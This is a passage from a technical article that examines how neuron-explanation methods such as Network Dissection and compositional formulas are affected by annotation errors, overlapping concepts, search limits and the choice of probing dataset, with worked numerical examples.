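Mu and Andreas attribute the reversal to the available concepts. The image concepts were things people had thought worth labeling in photographs of scenes, so a neuron that matches them is likely to be useful for recognizing scenes. The concepts for the language network were common words, parts of speech and how much vocabulary the two sentences share. Inference depends on much more than this, so a neuron that these concepts describe well is probably using a shortcut. For example, one neuron responds mainly when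 the hypothesis contains "nobody", and its formula has an IoU of 0.465. When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly predicted a contradiction.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because the two experiments also differ in the task, the network, the length of the formulas and the rule for when a neuron counts as active. The correlation for images is also modest, since an r of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

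A high IoU doesn't guarantee that a person can say what the neuron does. Mu and Andreas present four language neurons as their main examples, and they label the one with the highest IoU, 0.586, "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Most pairs of sentences probably meet those conditions, so a neuron that is active on most inputs would overlap heavily with the formula whatever it had learned.

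For high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for bias, Mu and Andreas also caution against treating a good match as causal proof that the model encodes the concept.

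## When labels are wrong or inconsistent

A concept can be in the vocabulary and still have a poor mask. IoU compares the neuron with the pixels that annotators marked, which aren't always the pixels that show the thing, so a mistake in the mask usually counts as a mistake by the neuron. Masks can go wrong in four ways:

- Unmarked instances: the annotator outlined three of the five lamps in a room.
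- False marks: a vase has the label "lamp".
- Imprecise outlines: the outline of a lamp takes in some of the wall behind it.
- Inconsistent naming: the same kind of thing is a "tree" in one photograph and a "palm tree" in another.

### How consistent ADE20K's labels are

One expert annotated all of ADE20K, using a dictionary of classes that grew as new things turned up instead of a fixed list. To measure consistency, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, asked the expert to annotate 61 of the images again after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label both times. The researchers also had two experienced outside annotators label 20 images and compared their labels with the expert's.

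| Reason for the difference | Expert, six months later: mean | Median | Better outside annotator: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 5.7% of pixels | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Naming | 6.0% | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| Objects missing from one version | 5.9% | 2.6% | 35.8% |

The median for naming is low because the expert changed hardly any names between rounds in most images. In a few images, though, a large region got a different name. In one photograph, the expert labeled the same area "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other.

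The outside annotators differed from the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels, mostly because they outlined fewer things. ADE20K is fairly consistent largely because one person labeled it, so a formula computed from it reflects that person's labeling habits. The 82.4% agreement between the expert's two rounds of labeling also measures only repeatability, since giving something the same wrong name both times counts as agreement.

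Other datasets suggest that the open-ended list of names accounts for part of the inconsistency. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports 98% agreement on 30 street images that were each annotated twice, by different people. Those annotators chose from a fixed list and could mark unclear regions as void, which the 98% excludes. People also seem to agree more about where an object's edges are than about whether to mark the object. In *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), five annotators worked on the same 186 kitchen images. For objects that all five outlined, the average IoU between two annotators' outlines was about 0.90, but 13% of the listed objects were outlined by only some annotators.

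The method in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) flagged 200 suspected errors in ADE20K, and 104 turned out to be real. Because the method picks out the most suspicious places, this proportion isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. The paper also found that "house" and "building" aren't clearly distinct in ADE20K, and that a segmentation network labeled most examples of both as "building". "House" was the best single concept for 12 of the neurons Mu and Andreas studied, and for some of them the choice of "house" over "building" may mean very little.

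### What label errors do to a perfect detector

Suppose a neuron detects a concept perfectly, so its mask covers exactly the R pixels where the concept appears. Annotators miss a fraction m of these pixels and falsely mark eR pixels elsewhere.

1. The two masks share the pixels that the annotators didn't miss, (1 − m)R.
2. The union consists of the whole neuron mask plus the false marks, (1 + e)R.
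3. The IoU is therefore (1 − m)/(1 + e).

With m = 0.3 and e = 0.1, a perfect detector scores 0.7/1.1, or 0.64. Any correctly labeled concept that covers more than 64% of the region and nothing outside it will score higher than the correct concept. Say the neuron detects lamps, and lampshades make up 70% of the lamp pixels. "Lampshade" then scores 0.70 and becomes the neuron's label, although the neuron responds just as much to the stands.

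With longer formulas, the search can use one concept's mask to fill gaps in another's. If the missed pixels are spread evenly over the lamps, "lamp OR lampshade" covers 91% of the region and scores 0.91/1.1, or 0.83. "Lampshade" is logically redundant, since every lampshade is part of a lamp, but here it serves as a proxy for the lamp pixels that nobody marked.

Real neurons are far from perfect detectors, and for them the damage from labeling errors depends on the concept's size. In the next table, the neuron mask has 1,000 pixels, the missed pixels are spread evenly over the concept, and the false marks all lie where the neuron is inactive.

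| True extent of the concept | IoU with correct labels | 30% missed | 10% falsely added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pixels, the same as the neuron mask | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.909 | 0.636 |
| 10,000 pixels, containing the neuron mask | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| 100 pixels, inside the neuron mask | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.069 |

Missed pixels barely affect the large concept's score, because most of them lie where the neuron is inactive, and removing them shrinks the union. The small concept's score falls by the full 30%. The two were tied when the labels were correct, so an annotator who misses the same share of every concept favors the more common one.

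Annotators don't miss things at random, though. If all 3,000 missed pixels of the large concept lie where the neuron is inactive, the concept's IoU with the neuron rises from 0.100 to 0.143. This could happen if the annotator outlined only the prominent lamps and the neuron also responded only to them. The word "lamp" would then seem to describe the neuron better than it does.

Imprecise outlines matter most for small objects. If an annotator draws the outline of a round object two pixels outside its true edge, the marked area has an IoU of 0.92 with the true area when the object's radius is 50 pixels, but only 0.69 when it is 10. For neurons in deep layers, this is probably the least important of the four faults, because their activation maps are too coarse for the neuron mask to follow the edge of a small object.

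Inconsistent naming splits one concept's mask across several labels. If annotators call 60% of vessels "boat" and the rest "ship", a perfect vessel detector scores 0.60 with "boat" and 1 with "boat OR ship". The longer formula leaves room for only one other concept when the limit is three. One of Mu and Andreas's neurons has the formula "boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier", and annotators could easily have used the first two words interchangeably. Broden merges synonyms, but that doesn't help when annotators label the same surface "snow" in one image and "ground" in another, because the words aren't synonyms.

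### Removing and adding labels on purpose

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng added random errors to correct labels to test whether each score is higher for the right concept than for one that is too narrow or too broad. In the missing labels test, they imitated a concept that is too narrow by deleting about half of the correct concept's labels at random. In the extra labels test, they imitated one that is too broad by adding the label to random inputs until it was about twice as common. They counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1.

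On average across eight groups of vision and language neurons, IoU fell for 93.6% of neurons when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels. Recall, the share of the neuron's activity that the concept covers, fell for 98.7% of neurons with missing labels and for none with extra labels, because extra labels cannot reduce that share. Precision, the share of the concept that the neuron covers, fell for 45.7% with missing labels and 99.8% with extra labels. Plain accuracy did badly on both tests because it mostly counts the many inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive.

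Of the 18 scores, only IoU, the F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. For simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly, each kind of damage cut the IoU to 0.5, in line with the formula above for m = 0.5 and for e = 1. Deleting only a quarter of the labels still lowered the IoU of 92% of neurons in one image classifier.

This sensitivity is useful in a score when the labels are right. When they are wrong, it penalizes the correct concept, and the IoU score alone doesn't show whether the labels or the concept is at fault. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the missing labels test, replacing the random halves with real subclasses from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. IoU fell for 91.6% of neurons with the subclasses and for 96.8% with the random halves. Removing half of a broad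 concept's labels therefore affects the score in much the same way as switching to a narrower concept with complete labels.

One could use precision instead, because randomly deleting labels doesn't change it on average. Oikarinen and colleagues regard this as desirable when a program generates the test images from text prompts, since only the images generated from "dog" are then labelled as dogs, even if other images also show dogs. But they advise against relying on such scores alone. In the lamp example, precision would make the problem worse, because "lampshade" has a precision of 1 and the badly drawn "lamp" mask has 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

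### Human masks against a model's masks

La Rosa and Gilpin came close to testing how much a second, independent set of labels changes the formulas for the 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They used the same images and neuron activations to compute formulas twice, first with ADE20K's human masks and then with masks from a segmentation model, which assigned each pixel one of the same 150 class names.

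| Activation range | Labels shared by the two sets of formulas | Mean IoU, human masks | Mean IoU, model masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 86% | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 5 (strongest) | 56% | 0.070 | 0.079 |

The average scores are close throughout, but above range 2 the agreement between the words falls as the activation rises. The high agreement in range 1 isn't very reassuring, because the formulas there are mostly default answers that contain little information about the neuron. At the strongest activations, which people usually care about most, almost half of the labels depend on who or what drew the masks. A close average score therefore doesn't show that two sets of masks lead to the same explanation.

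Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin consider these mistakes easy to spot in the images. Differences in naming were more frequent and harder to notice. One neuron's formula contained "cdplayer" with the human masks and "videoplayer" with the model's. Both words probably referred to the same media player, so neither formula is much evidence of whether the neuron distinguishes CDs from videos.

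To estimate how much of the disagreement was of this kind, they looked up the 150 names in WordNet. When a concept appeared in the human-mask formula but not in the model-mask one, they searched for a more general word that covered both it and a concept in the other formula. They ruled out very general words, such as "device" and "structure", and ignored any concept after NOT, since different exclusions often have the same effect on the overlap. They then replaced the specific names with the general one, made new masks and compared again. Three rounds of this reduced the 150 names to 101.

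For the concepts that WordNet couldn't unite, they checked how often the two competing concepts occurred together in the images that activated the explanation. The results were as follows:

- 4% of concepts could be united under a more general word;
- 8% occurred together in more than 75% of the images;
- 17% occurred together in more than half;
- 19% rarely or never occurred together.

La Rosa and Gilpin attribute the first two groups, 12% in all, to granularity. That seems too broad for the second group, whose examples include "mountain" and "hill" but also "traffic light" and "road", which are different things found on the same street. The 4% undercounts naming differences, because WordNet has no suitable common word for some obvious pairs, such as "cushion" and "pillow".

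The four shares also add up to 48%, whereas 56% agreement in range 5 leaves only 44% to explain. The paper gives its 12% as a share of "the total concepts" and doesn't reconcile the two figures. They may have different bases, or the rounds of merging may have changed which concepts counted as missing. The shares roughly show the relative size of each group, but they can't be treated as a breakdown of the 44%.

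### Disagreement doesn't show which labels are wrong

The percentages don't distinguish between different causes of disagreement between the annotator and the model. Both sets of masks may be defensible for "cdplayer" and "videoplayer", but the model was wrong about the tanks. In other cases the annotator may have skipped an object that the model found, or both may have used the closest available word for something the vocabulary lacks.

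The slightly higher IoU of the model's masks in range 5 doesn't settle the matter either. The difference of 0.009 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.044 across neurons. Even a large difference would be ambiguous, because two networks can make the same mistake. If the probed network and the segmentation model both mistake tanks for arcade machines, a mask that includes the tanks will fit an "arcade machine" neuron better than a correct mask would.

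The comparison also lacks a baseline. Two human annotations of the same images would produce some different formulas too, since ADE20K's annotator labeled 17.6% of the pixels differently after six months. Without knowing how many formulas would change between human annotations, it is hard to say how much of the 44% is due to using a model.

For a single neuron, a person could settle the question by re-outlining the disputed concepts in a sample of images, without seeing the neuron's activations or either set of masks. The sample should include images where the neuron is inactive, because false marks and missed objects in those images also affect the score.

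## Concepts that occur together or overlap

Two concepts that usually appear together can be hard to tell apart even when the labels are accurate. If nearly every pool table in a dataset has a lamp above it, a neuron that responds to pool tables will usually be active in photographs that also show a lamp. The images then contain little evidence about which one the neuron responds to, and a few labeling errors can determine which concept enters the formula.

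### What AND and NOT can separate

Pool tables and lamps appear in the same photographs but occupy different pixels. If a photograph has the scene label "bedroom", a bed in it is labeled both "bed" and "bedroom". A lampshade's mask should lie entirely inside the lamp's mask, and the mask for a specific name, such as "cat", should lie inside the mask for a more general one, such as "animal".

| Relation between A and B | Example | "A AND B" covers | "A AND NOT B" covers | What can tell A from B |
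|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, different pixels | pool table, lamp | nothing | all of A | photographs with only one of them, or activity on only one of them |
| Partly the same pixels | bed, bedroom | beds in bedrooms | beds elsewhere | beds outside bedrooms, and the rest of each bedroom |
| A inside B | lampshade, lamp | all of A | nothing | the parts of B outside A |

No formula could describe a neuron that responded to pool tables only when a lamp hung above them, because the pool table and lamp masks share no pixels. A formula can refer to an object's surroundings only through a label, such as "bedroom", that also covers the object.

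When one concept lies inside another, AND returns the smaller mask and OR returns the larger one. Only excluding the part from the whole gives a new mask, as in "lamp AND NOT lampshade", which leaves the stand.

Pixels with both labels count equally toward both concepts' scores, so any difference between the scores comes from pixels with only one label. If every bed in the dataset is in a bedroom, "bed" and "bed AND bedroom" have the same mask, and the score can't show whether the neuron responds to beds only when they are in bedrooms. Testing the neuron on photographs of beds in hospital wards or furniture shops could show whether it does.

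The position of a neuron's activity also helps to show whether it responds to a pool table or to the table's lamp, but this evidence is limited. The final activation maps of a ResNet-18 are usually 7 by 7, so after enlargement the active area may cover both objects. Each value in the map can also depend on much of the photograph, so activity over the table could still be a response to the lamp. Three of the neurons that Mu and Andreas explained have the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub", and two more have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These neurons may respond to the fixtures, or to the tiles and white surfaces around them.

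### How ten missing labels change the answer

A few images can determine which of two overlapping concepts better matches a neuron. In an invented example, each concept has one yes-or-no label per image, and a neuron fires on exactly the 100 images that contain a pool table. Lamps appear in 95 of these images and in 5 other images, all of bedrooms. With complete labels, "pool table" has an IoU of 1 and "lamp" has an IoU of 95/105, or 0.905.

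Now suppose annotators missed the pool table in ten images, all of which also contain a lamp.

| Formula | Images it covers | Shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool table | 90 | 90 | 0.900 |
| lamp | 100 | 95 | 0.905 |
| pool table OR lamp | 105 | 100 | 0.952 |
| (pool table OR lamp) AND NOT bed | 100 | 100 | 1.000 |

"Lamp" now scores highest among the single concepts, although the neuron's behavior hasn't changed. It takes at least ten missing labels to reverse the order, since with nine missing "pool table" would still score 0.91. Ten are enough because the two concepts differ on only ten images, five with a pool table but no lamp and five with a lamp but no pool table. If lamps appeared in 50 images without a pool table instead of 5, "lamp" would score only 95/150, or 0.633, and "pool table" would stay ahead with up to 36 labels missing.

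The longer formulas hide the error. "Pool table OR lamp" scores higher than either concept alone because the lamp labels make up for the missing pool table labels. This formula seems to describe a polysemantic neuron, or one that responds to games rooms in general. Adding "AND NOT bed" then excludes the five bedrooms, so a formula with two irrelevant concepts, "lamp" and "bed", gets a perfect score.

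La Rosa and Gilpin attributed disagreements between human and model masks to granularity when the competing concepts shared more than 75% of the active images. The example also shows a weakness in this criterion. A pool table and a lamp share 95% of the active images, so they would meet it although they are different objects. The count also leaves out images where the neuron is inactive, such as the five bedrooms, which are half of the evidence that separates the two concepts.

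### Why negated terms are often interchangeable

"Bed" is useful in the last formula only because it marks the five bedrooms and none of the pool table images. If "pillow" and "wardrobe" mark the same five, replacing "AND NOT bed" with "AND NOT pillow" or "AND NOT wardrobe" also gives a score of exactly 1. The neuron doesn't need to be sensitive to beds, pillows or wardrobes, because it is inactive in those images due to the absence of a pool table.

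With pixel masks, the scores are usually nearly equal rather than identical. Suppose a formula's mask shares I pixels with the neuron's mask and their union has U pixels, giving a score of I/U. Excluding a concept removes s active pixels and e inactive ones from the formula's mask, which changes the score to (I − s)/(U − e). The score rises whenever s/e is less than I/U. An exclusion that removes only inactive pixels always raises the score, and for a given formula the increase depends only on how many it removes.

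For instance, a formula with I = 300 and U = 3,000 scores 0.1000. Excluding "railing" removes 30 inactive pixels and raises the score to 0.1010, while excluding "fence" removes 25 and raises it to 0.1008. The search picks "railing", but it could have picked "fence" if an annotator had outlined one more fence. The exclusions of doors, curtains and armchairs in the formula for Mu and Andreas's neuron 30 probably also depend on small differences like this.

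The search has many such terms to choose from. La Rosa and Gilpin note that AND NOT can attach to many formulas, for example to rule out each color in turn, and that it affects the late stages of the search more than the other connectives. An exclusion is more informative when it removes a large part of the mask and no other concept removes nearly the same pixels. In the earlier example of water and rivers, "NOT blue" removed nearly half of the mask, and few other concepts could match that.

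An exclusion can also have no effect on some of the concepts it applies to. One formula that La Rosa and Gilpin obtained with beam search is "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't show whether the neuron responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms, as the formula might suggest. Some flowers appear in dining rooms, so the exclusion affects only flowers. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" makes this explicit and has the same mask.

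### Searching for the best formula

Overlapping concepts also make the search harder. Beam search drops partial formulas that score poorly, even if adding one more concept would make them the best. The masks in this table come from an illustration by La Rosa and Gilpin, where 1 means the pixel is marked.

| | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
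| Concept A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Concept B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Concept C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

A search that keeps one formula at each step starts with B, moves to "B AND A", which scores 2/3, and then finds no improvement. But "(C AND NOT A) OR B" covers pixels 1 to 4 and scores 3/4. The search never reaches it because "C AND NOT A" covers only pixel 3 and scores 1/3.

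La Rosa and Gilpin's method finds the best formula without calculating every exact score. It begins by dividing the labeled pixels into unique pixels, which carry exactly one label, and common pixels, which carry several. In the table, pixels 3 and 4 are unique and the rest are common. The IoU of a formula is then

IoU = (shared unique + shared common) / (neuron mask + extra unique + extra common),

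where "shared" pixels are in both the formula's mask and the neuron mask, and "extra" pixels are in the formula's mask only. For concept B, this gives (0 + 2)/(3 + 1 + 0), or 2/4 as before. The equation holds as long as no connective can mark a pixel that none of the formula's concepts covers. OR, AND and AND NOT all meet this condition.

The division helps because each connective has a predictable effect on unique pixels. OR keeps those from both sides, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps only those from the left side. The program can therefore calculate their exact number without comparing masks.

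For common pixels, it can only calculate limits on how many a formula covers. Suppose 100 pixels of the neuron mask carry several labels, and concept A covers 60 of them while concept B covers 70. Then A AND B covers between 30 and 60 of these pixels, A OR B covers between 70 and 100, and A AND NOT B covers between 0 and 30.

The search uses these limits as follows.

1. Count the shared and extra pixels of every single concept.
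2. For each concept, estimate the highest and lowest scores that formulas starting with it could reach.
3. Take the candidate with the highest possible score. If it can still grow, extend it with every concept and connective and estimate the results. If it is complete, calculate its exact IoU.
4. Discard every candidate whose highest possible score is below a score that the search is already sure of reaching. Repeat from step 3 until no candidates remain.

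The high estimates are calculated for the best case. For OR, this means that the concepts still to be added are the ones that overlap most with the neuron, and that these overlaps all fall on different pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin prove for each connective that the estimate is never below the true score, so step 4 can't discard the best formula. To save time, the program first makes rough estimates from totals over the whole dataset, then refines them image by image only for promising candidates.

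Overlap between concepts greatly increases the computation the search needs. For a ResNet-18 and 847 ADE20K classes that never overlap, the search made about 2.7 million estimates per neuron. With Broden's 1,198 overlapping concepts, it made about 128 million, 48 times as many, although there were only about three times as many possible three-concept formulas. It computed exact scores for only 47 formulas per neuron on average and took about 96 minutes. The original beam search took about 99 minutes, and a beam search guided by the new estimates took two.

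### How often beam search falls short

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on three networks trained on Places365, using Broden's concepts, formulas of at most three concepts and a beam size of five.

| | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons where the formulas differ | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| Of these: different concepts, different score | 76% | 93% | 73% |
| Same concepts arranged differently, different score | 6% | 5% | 0% |
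| Same score, different arrangement | 17% | 2% | 27% |
| Mean IoU where they differ, beam search | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mean IoU where they differ, optimal search | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.041 |

The paper's figure of 10 to 40% includes cases where both formulas have the same score, such as the one with the ball pit. Excluding these ties, beam search found a lower score than the optimal search for about 7% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet-161. The average loss in score is small, between 0.002 and 0.004. In DenseNet-161, where the searches disagree most often, the affected neurons have a mean score close to 0.04. La Rosa and Gilpin advise against running the optimal search on neurons below that level, because it is slow and its results are of little interest.

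A further test covered 50 DenseNet-161 neurons with activation range 5, which is broader than the top 0.5%. In this test, 33% of the beam search formulas were not optimal, and a quarter of those used the right concepts but arranged them in a way that scored lower. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that broader ranges make the best arrangement harder to find, but the evidence is weak because that quarter is only about four neurons.

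Small average differences can still change what a reader would conclude about a particular neuron, as with these three from ResNet-18.

| Neuron | Beam search (IoU) | Optimal search (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR indoor control tower OR home dinette (0.0875) | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior (0.1001) |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow (0.0435) | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool (0.0466) |
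| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat (0.0687) | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop (0.0691) |

Neuron 30 shows the clearest gain. It is probably the neuron 30 that Mu and Andreas studied, whose score rose only to 0.089 with up to ten concepts. If so, the optimal search found a higher-scoring formula with only three, though the comparison is approximate because the vocabularies differ slightly. Beam search must have dropped "table AND dining room" before it could add the balcony, probably because the pair scores poorly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin report that the formulas beam search misses often contain AND or AND NOT, the connectives that depend on overlap.

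For neuron 41, the optimal formula scores only 0.0004 higher than the beam search formula. The optimal formula mentions pink mountains, while the beam search formula has the more sensible pair "butcher's shop" and "meat". Relabeling a few images could reverse the ranking, so there is little reason to prefer the optimal formula. For neuron 39, the optimal formula replaces bedding with a list that includes two kinds of pool, and scores 0.003 higher.

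La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that formulas with very different concepts can have the same or similar scores. They suggest allowing longer formulas or returning every formula within a chosen distance of the best score, although both give the reader more to interpret. A list of formulas with similar scores would at least show which concepts recur. If "butcher's shop" appeared in all of the best twenty formulas for neuron 41 and "mountain" in only one, the reader would know to give "butcher's shop" more weight.

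### Optimal for the given masks

The guarantee applies only to one set of images, masks and connectives, and to one maximum length. In the pool table example with ten missing labels, "lamp" is the optimal single concept, so an exact search would return it. A better search removes only search errors. It can even make labeling errors more visible in the formulas, because it finds every combination whose scores they inflate.

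The guarantee also covers only formulas that the search can build from left to right without repeating a concept. In the six-pixel example, "(A AND B) OR (C AND NOT A)" covers exactly pixels 1, 2 and 3 and has an IoU of 1. It uses A twice and joins two compound parts, so the search can't build it and returns the formula with an IoU of 3/4 instead. La Rosa and Gilpin think capturing neurons with several parallel functions would probably require both longer formulas and a less restrictive way of building them.

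When two formulas have the same mask, the optimality guarantee applies to both. The optimal search returned the clearer version of the ball pit formula, but not because of its IoU, since rearranging the terms didn't change the score.

### Separating concepts by editing images

If the dataset has too few images with only one of two correlated concepts, researchers can make some. For the pool table neuron, they could erase the lamp above a pool table, or paste a lamp into a room without a pool table, and see whether the neuron's activation changes.

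Mu and Andreas did something similar with "copy-paste" adversarial examples. For a given scene type, they found the neurons with the largest weights toward it in the network's final step, which turns the neurons' outputs into a prediction. They then looked among these for neurons whose formulas suggested a coincidence in the training photographs or a mixture of unrelated things. They edited a photograph by hand to match or contradict the formula and checked whether the prediction changed. They also tested the edited images on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, three other networks trained on Places365.

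One of the main contributors to the prediction "swimming hole" is a neuron that responds to water that isn't blue. In natural photographs, the color of water tends to vary with the kind of place, but an edit can change the color alone. When Mu and Andreas made the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the prediction changed to "grotto" in many of the networks. They take this consistency as a sign that the networks learned a bias in the training data.

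Another neuron contributes to "clean room", a dust-free laboratory or factory room, and also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". The effect was quite reliable when Mu and Andreas varied the igloo's size and position, although a very small igloo did not change the prediction. The effect did not occur in the other networks, so they consider it peculiar to the ResNet-18 they had probed. Pasting the cradle into a street had a less reliable effect, even within that network.

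These tests go beyond overlap scores, because they change one thing and measure the result. They still leave several explanations open:

- The reported result is the network's prediction, which depends on all 512 neurons in the layer. An igloo changes many of them, so the targeted neuron may not be responsible. A stricter test would hold that neuron at its original value and see whether the prediction still changes.
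- An edit changes more than the intended concept. A pasted igloo adds a white surface, a curved outline and an unnatural edge, and any of these could cause the effect. Pasting other white objects of the same size would help to rule some of them out.
- Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand and don't report how often such edits fail, so the examples show that a formula can suggest a successful edit, but not how reliably formulas do so.
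- An effect that carries over doesn't show that the other networks have a matching neuron, since they could have learned the same bias in a different form. An effect that fails to carry over is no evidence against the formula, which described only one neuron in one network.

Editing images also can't separate two concepts when one includes the other by definition. A researcher can cut a lampshade off its lamp, but any cat in an image is also an animal. To find out whether a neuron responds to cats or to animals in general, the researcher needs images of other animals.

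## What changes when the probing images change

Each human-drawn mask belongs to a particular photograph. To probe a network with new photographs, researchers must either pay annotators to draw new masks or switch to another dataset that already has masks, and that dataset comes with its own list of concepts. Two studies that probe the same network with different images therefore usually use different vocabularies too, so a difference between their formulas could come from the images or the vocabulary.

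Changing the probing images can change a neuron's explanation even if the concept vocabulary stays the same. The threshold for the neuron mask is set so that the top 0.5% of activations lie above it, whatever the images show. If nothing in them activates the neuron strongly, the mask consists of the strongest of its weak responses. The activation ranges also depend on the images, because K-Means clusters the activation values the neuron produces on them. The images determine how many pixels each concept covers, which limits the IoU it can reach.

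In an invented example, a neuron responds to half of all pool table pixels, half of all horse pixels and nothing else. One dataset has 1,000 pool table pixels and 20 horse pixels, so the neuron mask has 510 pixels. The IoU is 500/1,010, or 0.50, for "pool table" and 10/520, or 0.02, for "horse", so the neuron is labeled "pool table". If the two counts were reversed, the same neuron would be labeled "horse", even with the same vocabulary.

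### One network, probed with ADE20K and with Pascal

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They probed a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 separately with two parts of Broden, 19,733 images from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal. With Network Dissection, 123 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 with some concept in each dataset. Of these, 60 had "very different" labels in the two datasets according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. Deciding which labels are very different takes judgment.

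| Neuron | ADE20K label (IoU) | Pascal label (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 183 | person (0.041) | horse (0.187) |
| 248 | bed (0.127) | TV monitor (0.063) |

"Autobus" and "bus" are two names for one thing, and runways and airplanes appear in the same photographs. Words missing from Pascal may explain some of the other changes, but not the last two in the table, because "person" and "bed" were both available there and other neurons received them as labels. For neuron 248, "TV monitor" scored highest in Pascal with an IoU of 0.063, so the IoU with "bed" must have fallen from 0.127 to that level or lower. In the full list, at least a dozen neurons received a quite different label in Pascal even though the ADE20K word was available.

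The photographs themselves differ a good deal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. ADE20K's bedroom photographs show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room around it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic neurons didn't explain the result, because only 7 of the 69 neurons with two labels had an IoU above 0.04 with both. That doesn't follow, because the neuron in the invented example responds equally to both things and still has an IoU of only 0.02 with whichever is rare. With more realistic numbers, a neuron that is active on a third of a concept's pixels would have an IoU of only about 0.03 with it if the concept covers 0.05% of all pixels.

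### Comparisons that keep the words fixed

The same paper has a second comparison, in which the concept words stay the same. It uses TCAV, a method that represents a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one linear classifier on ADE20K and another on Pascal to separate images that contain the concept from images that don't. Each classifier gave a direction, and they measured the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

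The average was only 0.078 in the text, or 0.087 in the accompanying table. "Ceiling" reached 0.267, while "rock" was at −0.024. The classifiers worked well on their own datasets, with average areas under the ROC curve of 92.0% and 88.1%.

The low similarity probably exaggerates the effect of the images. Activations in a layer are correlated, so two classifiers can have quite different weights and still classify nearly every image the same way. Applying the ADE20K classifiers to Pascal photographs would have shown whether that happened here. The two datasets also had different annotators, who may not have meant exactly the same thing by "box" or "pole".

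Another test, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, uses no concepts. They discarded the network's final layer, which turns its features into a prediction, and trained a new one on the probing images to reproduce the original predictions. The original layer would score 100% on this test. The new one reached 75.7% accuracy with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, so neither set of photographs contained enough information to recover how the network uses its features. ADE20K has nearly twice as many images, which may account for part of its lead. When they repeated the test with a bird classifier and photographs from the dataset it was built for, the new layer reached 89.3%.

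They therefore recommended probing a network with images similar to the ones it learned from. They acknowledged that this was hard in 2022 because few large datasets had concept labels, so researchers mostly had to use Broden or a collection of bird photographs.

### Concepts that are hard to learn

The paper also questions whether networks learn the annotated concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognizes these objects first and infers the room from them, which seems unlikely if toilets are harder to learn than bathrooms.

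To measure this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. They scored the classifiers by normalized average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for Places365 scene types. The scene type "bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five concepts that contributed most to its explanation, which ranged from "toilet" (39.9%) down to "screen door" (9.6%). People also had trouble recognizing the concepts. In a study with 125 participants, they recognized 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check and 57% when they had 32.

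The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. The network that produced the scene scores learned those scenes from a much larger collection of images, while some concepts had little more than ten examples. A whole-image classifier can also miss a small object that a single neuron marks accurately. A low score is a reason to doubt a concept in a formula, but it may only mean that the probing dataset has too few examples of that concept.

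### A bird classifier probed with rooms and streets

La Rosa and Gilpin later tried a much worse match between network and images. They wanted to explain 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs that lacks suitable human-annotated masks. To see what would happen if researchers borrowed masks from another dataset, they probed the network with ADE20K.

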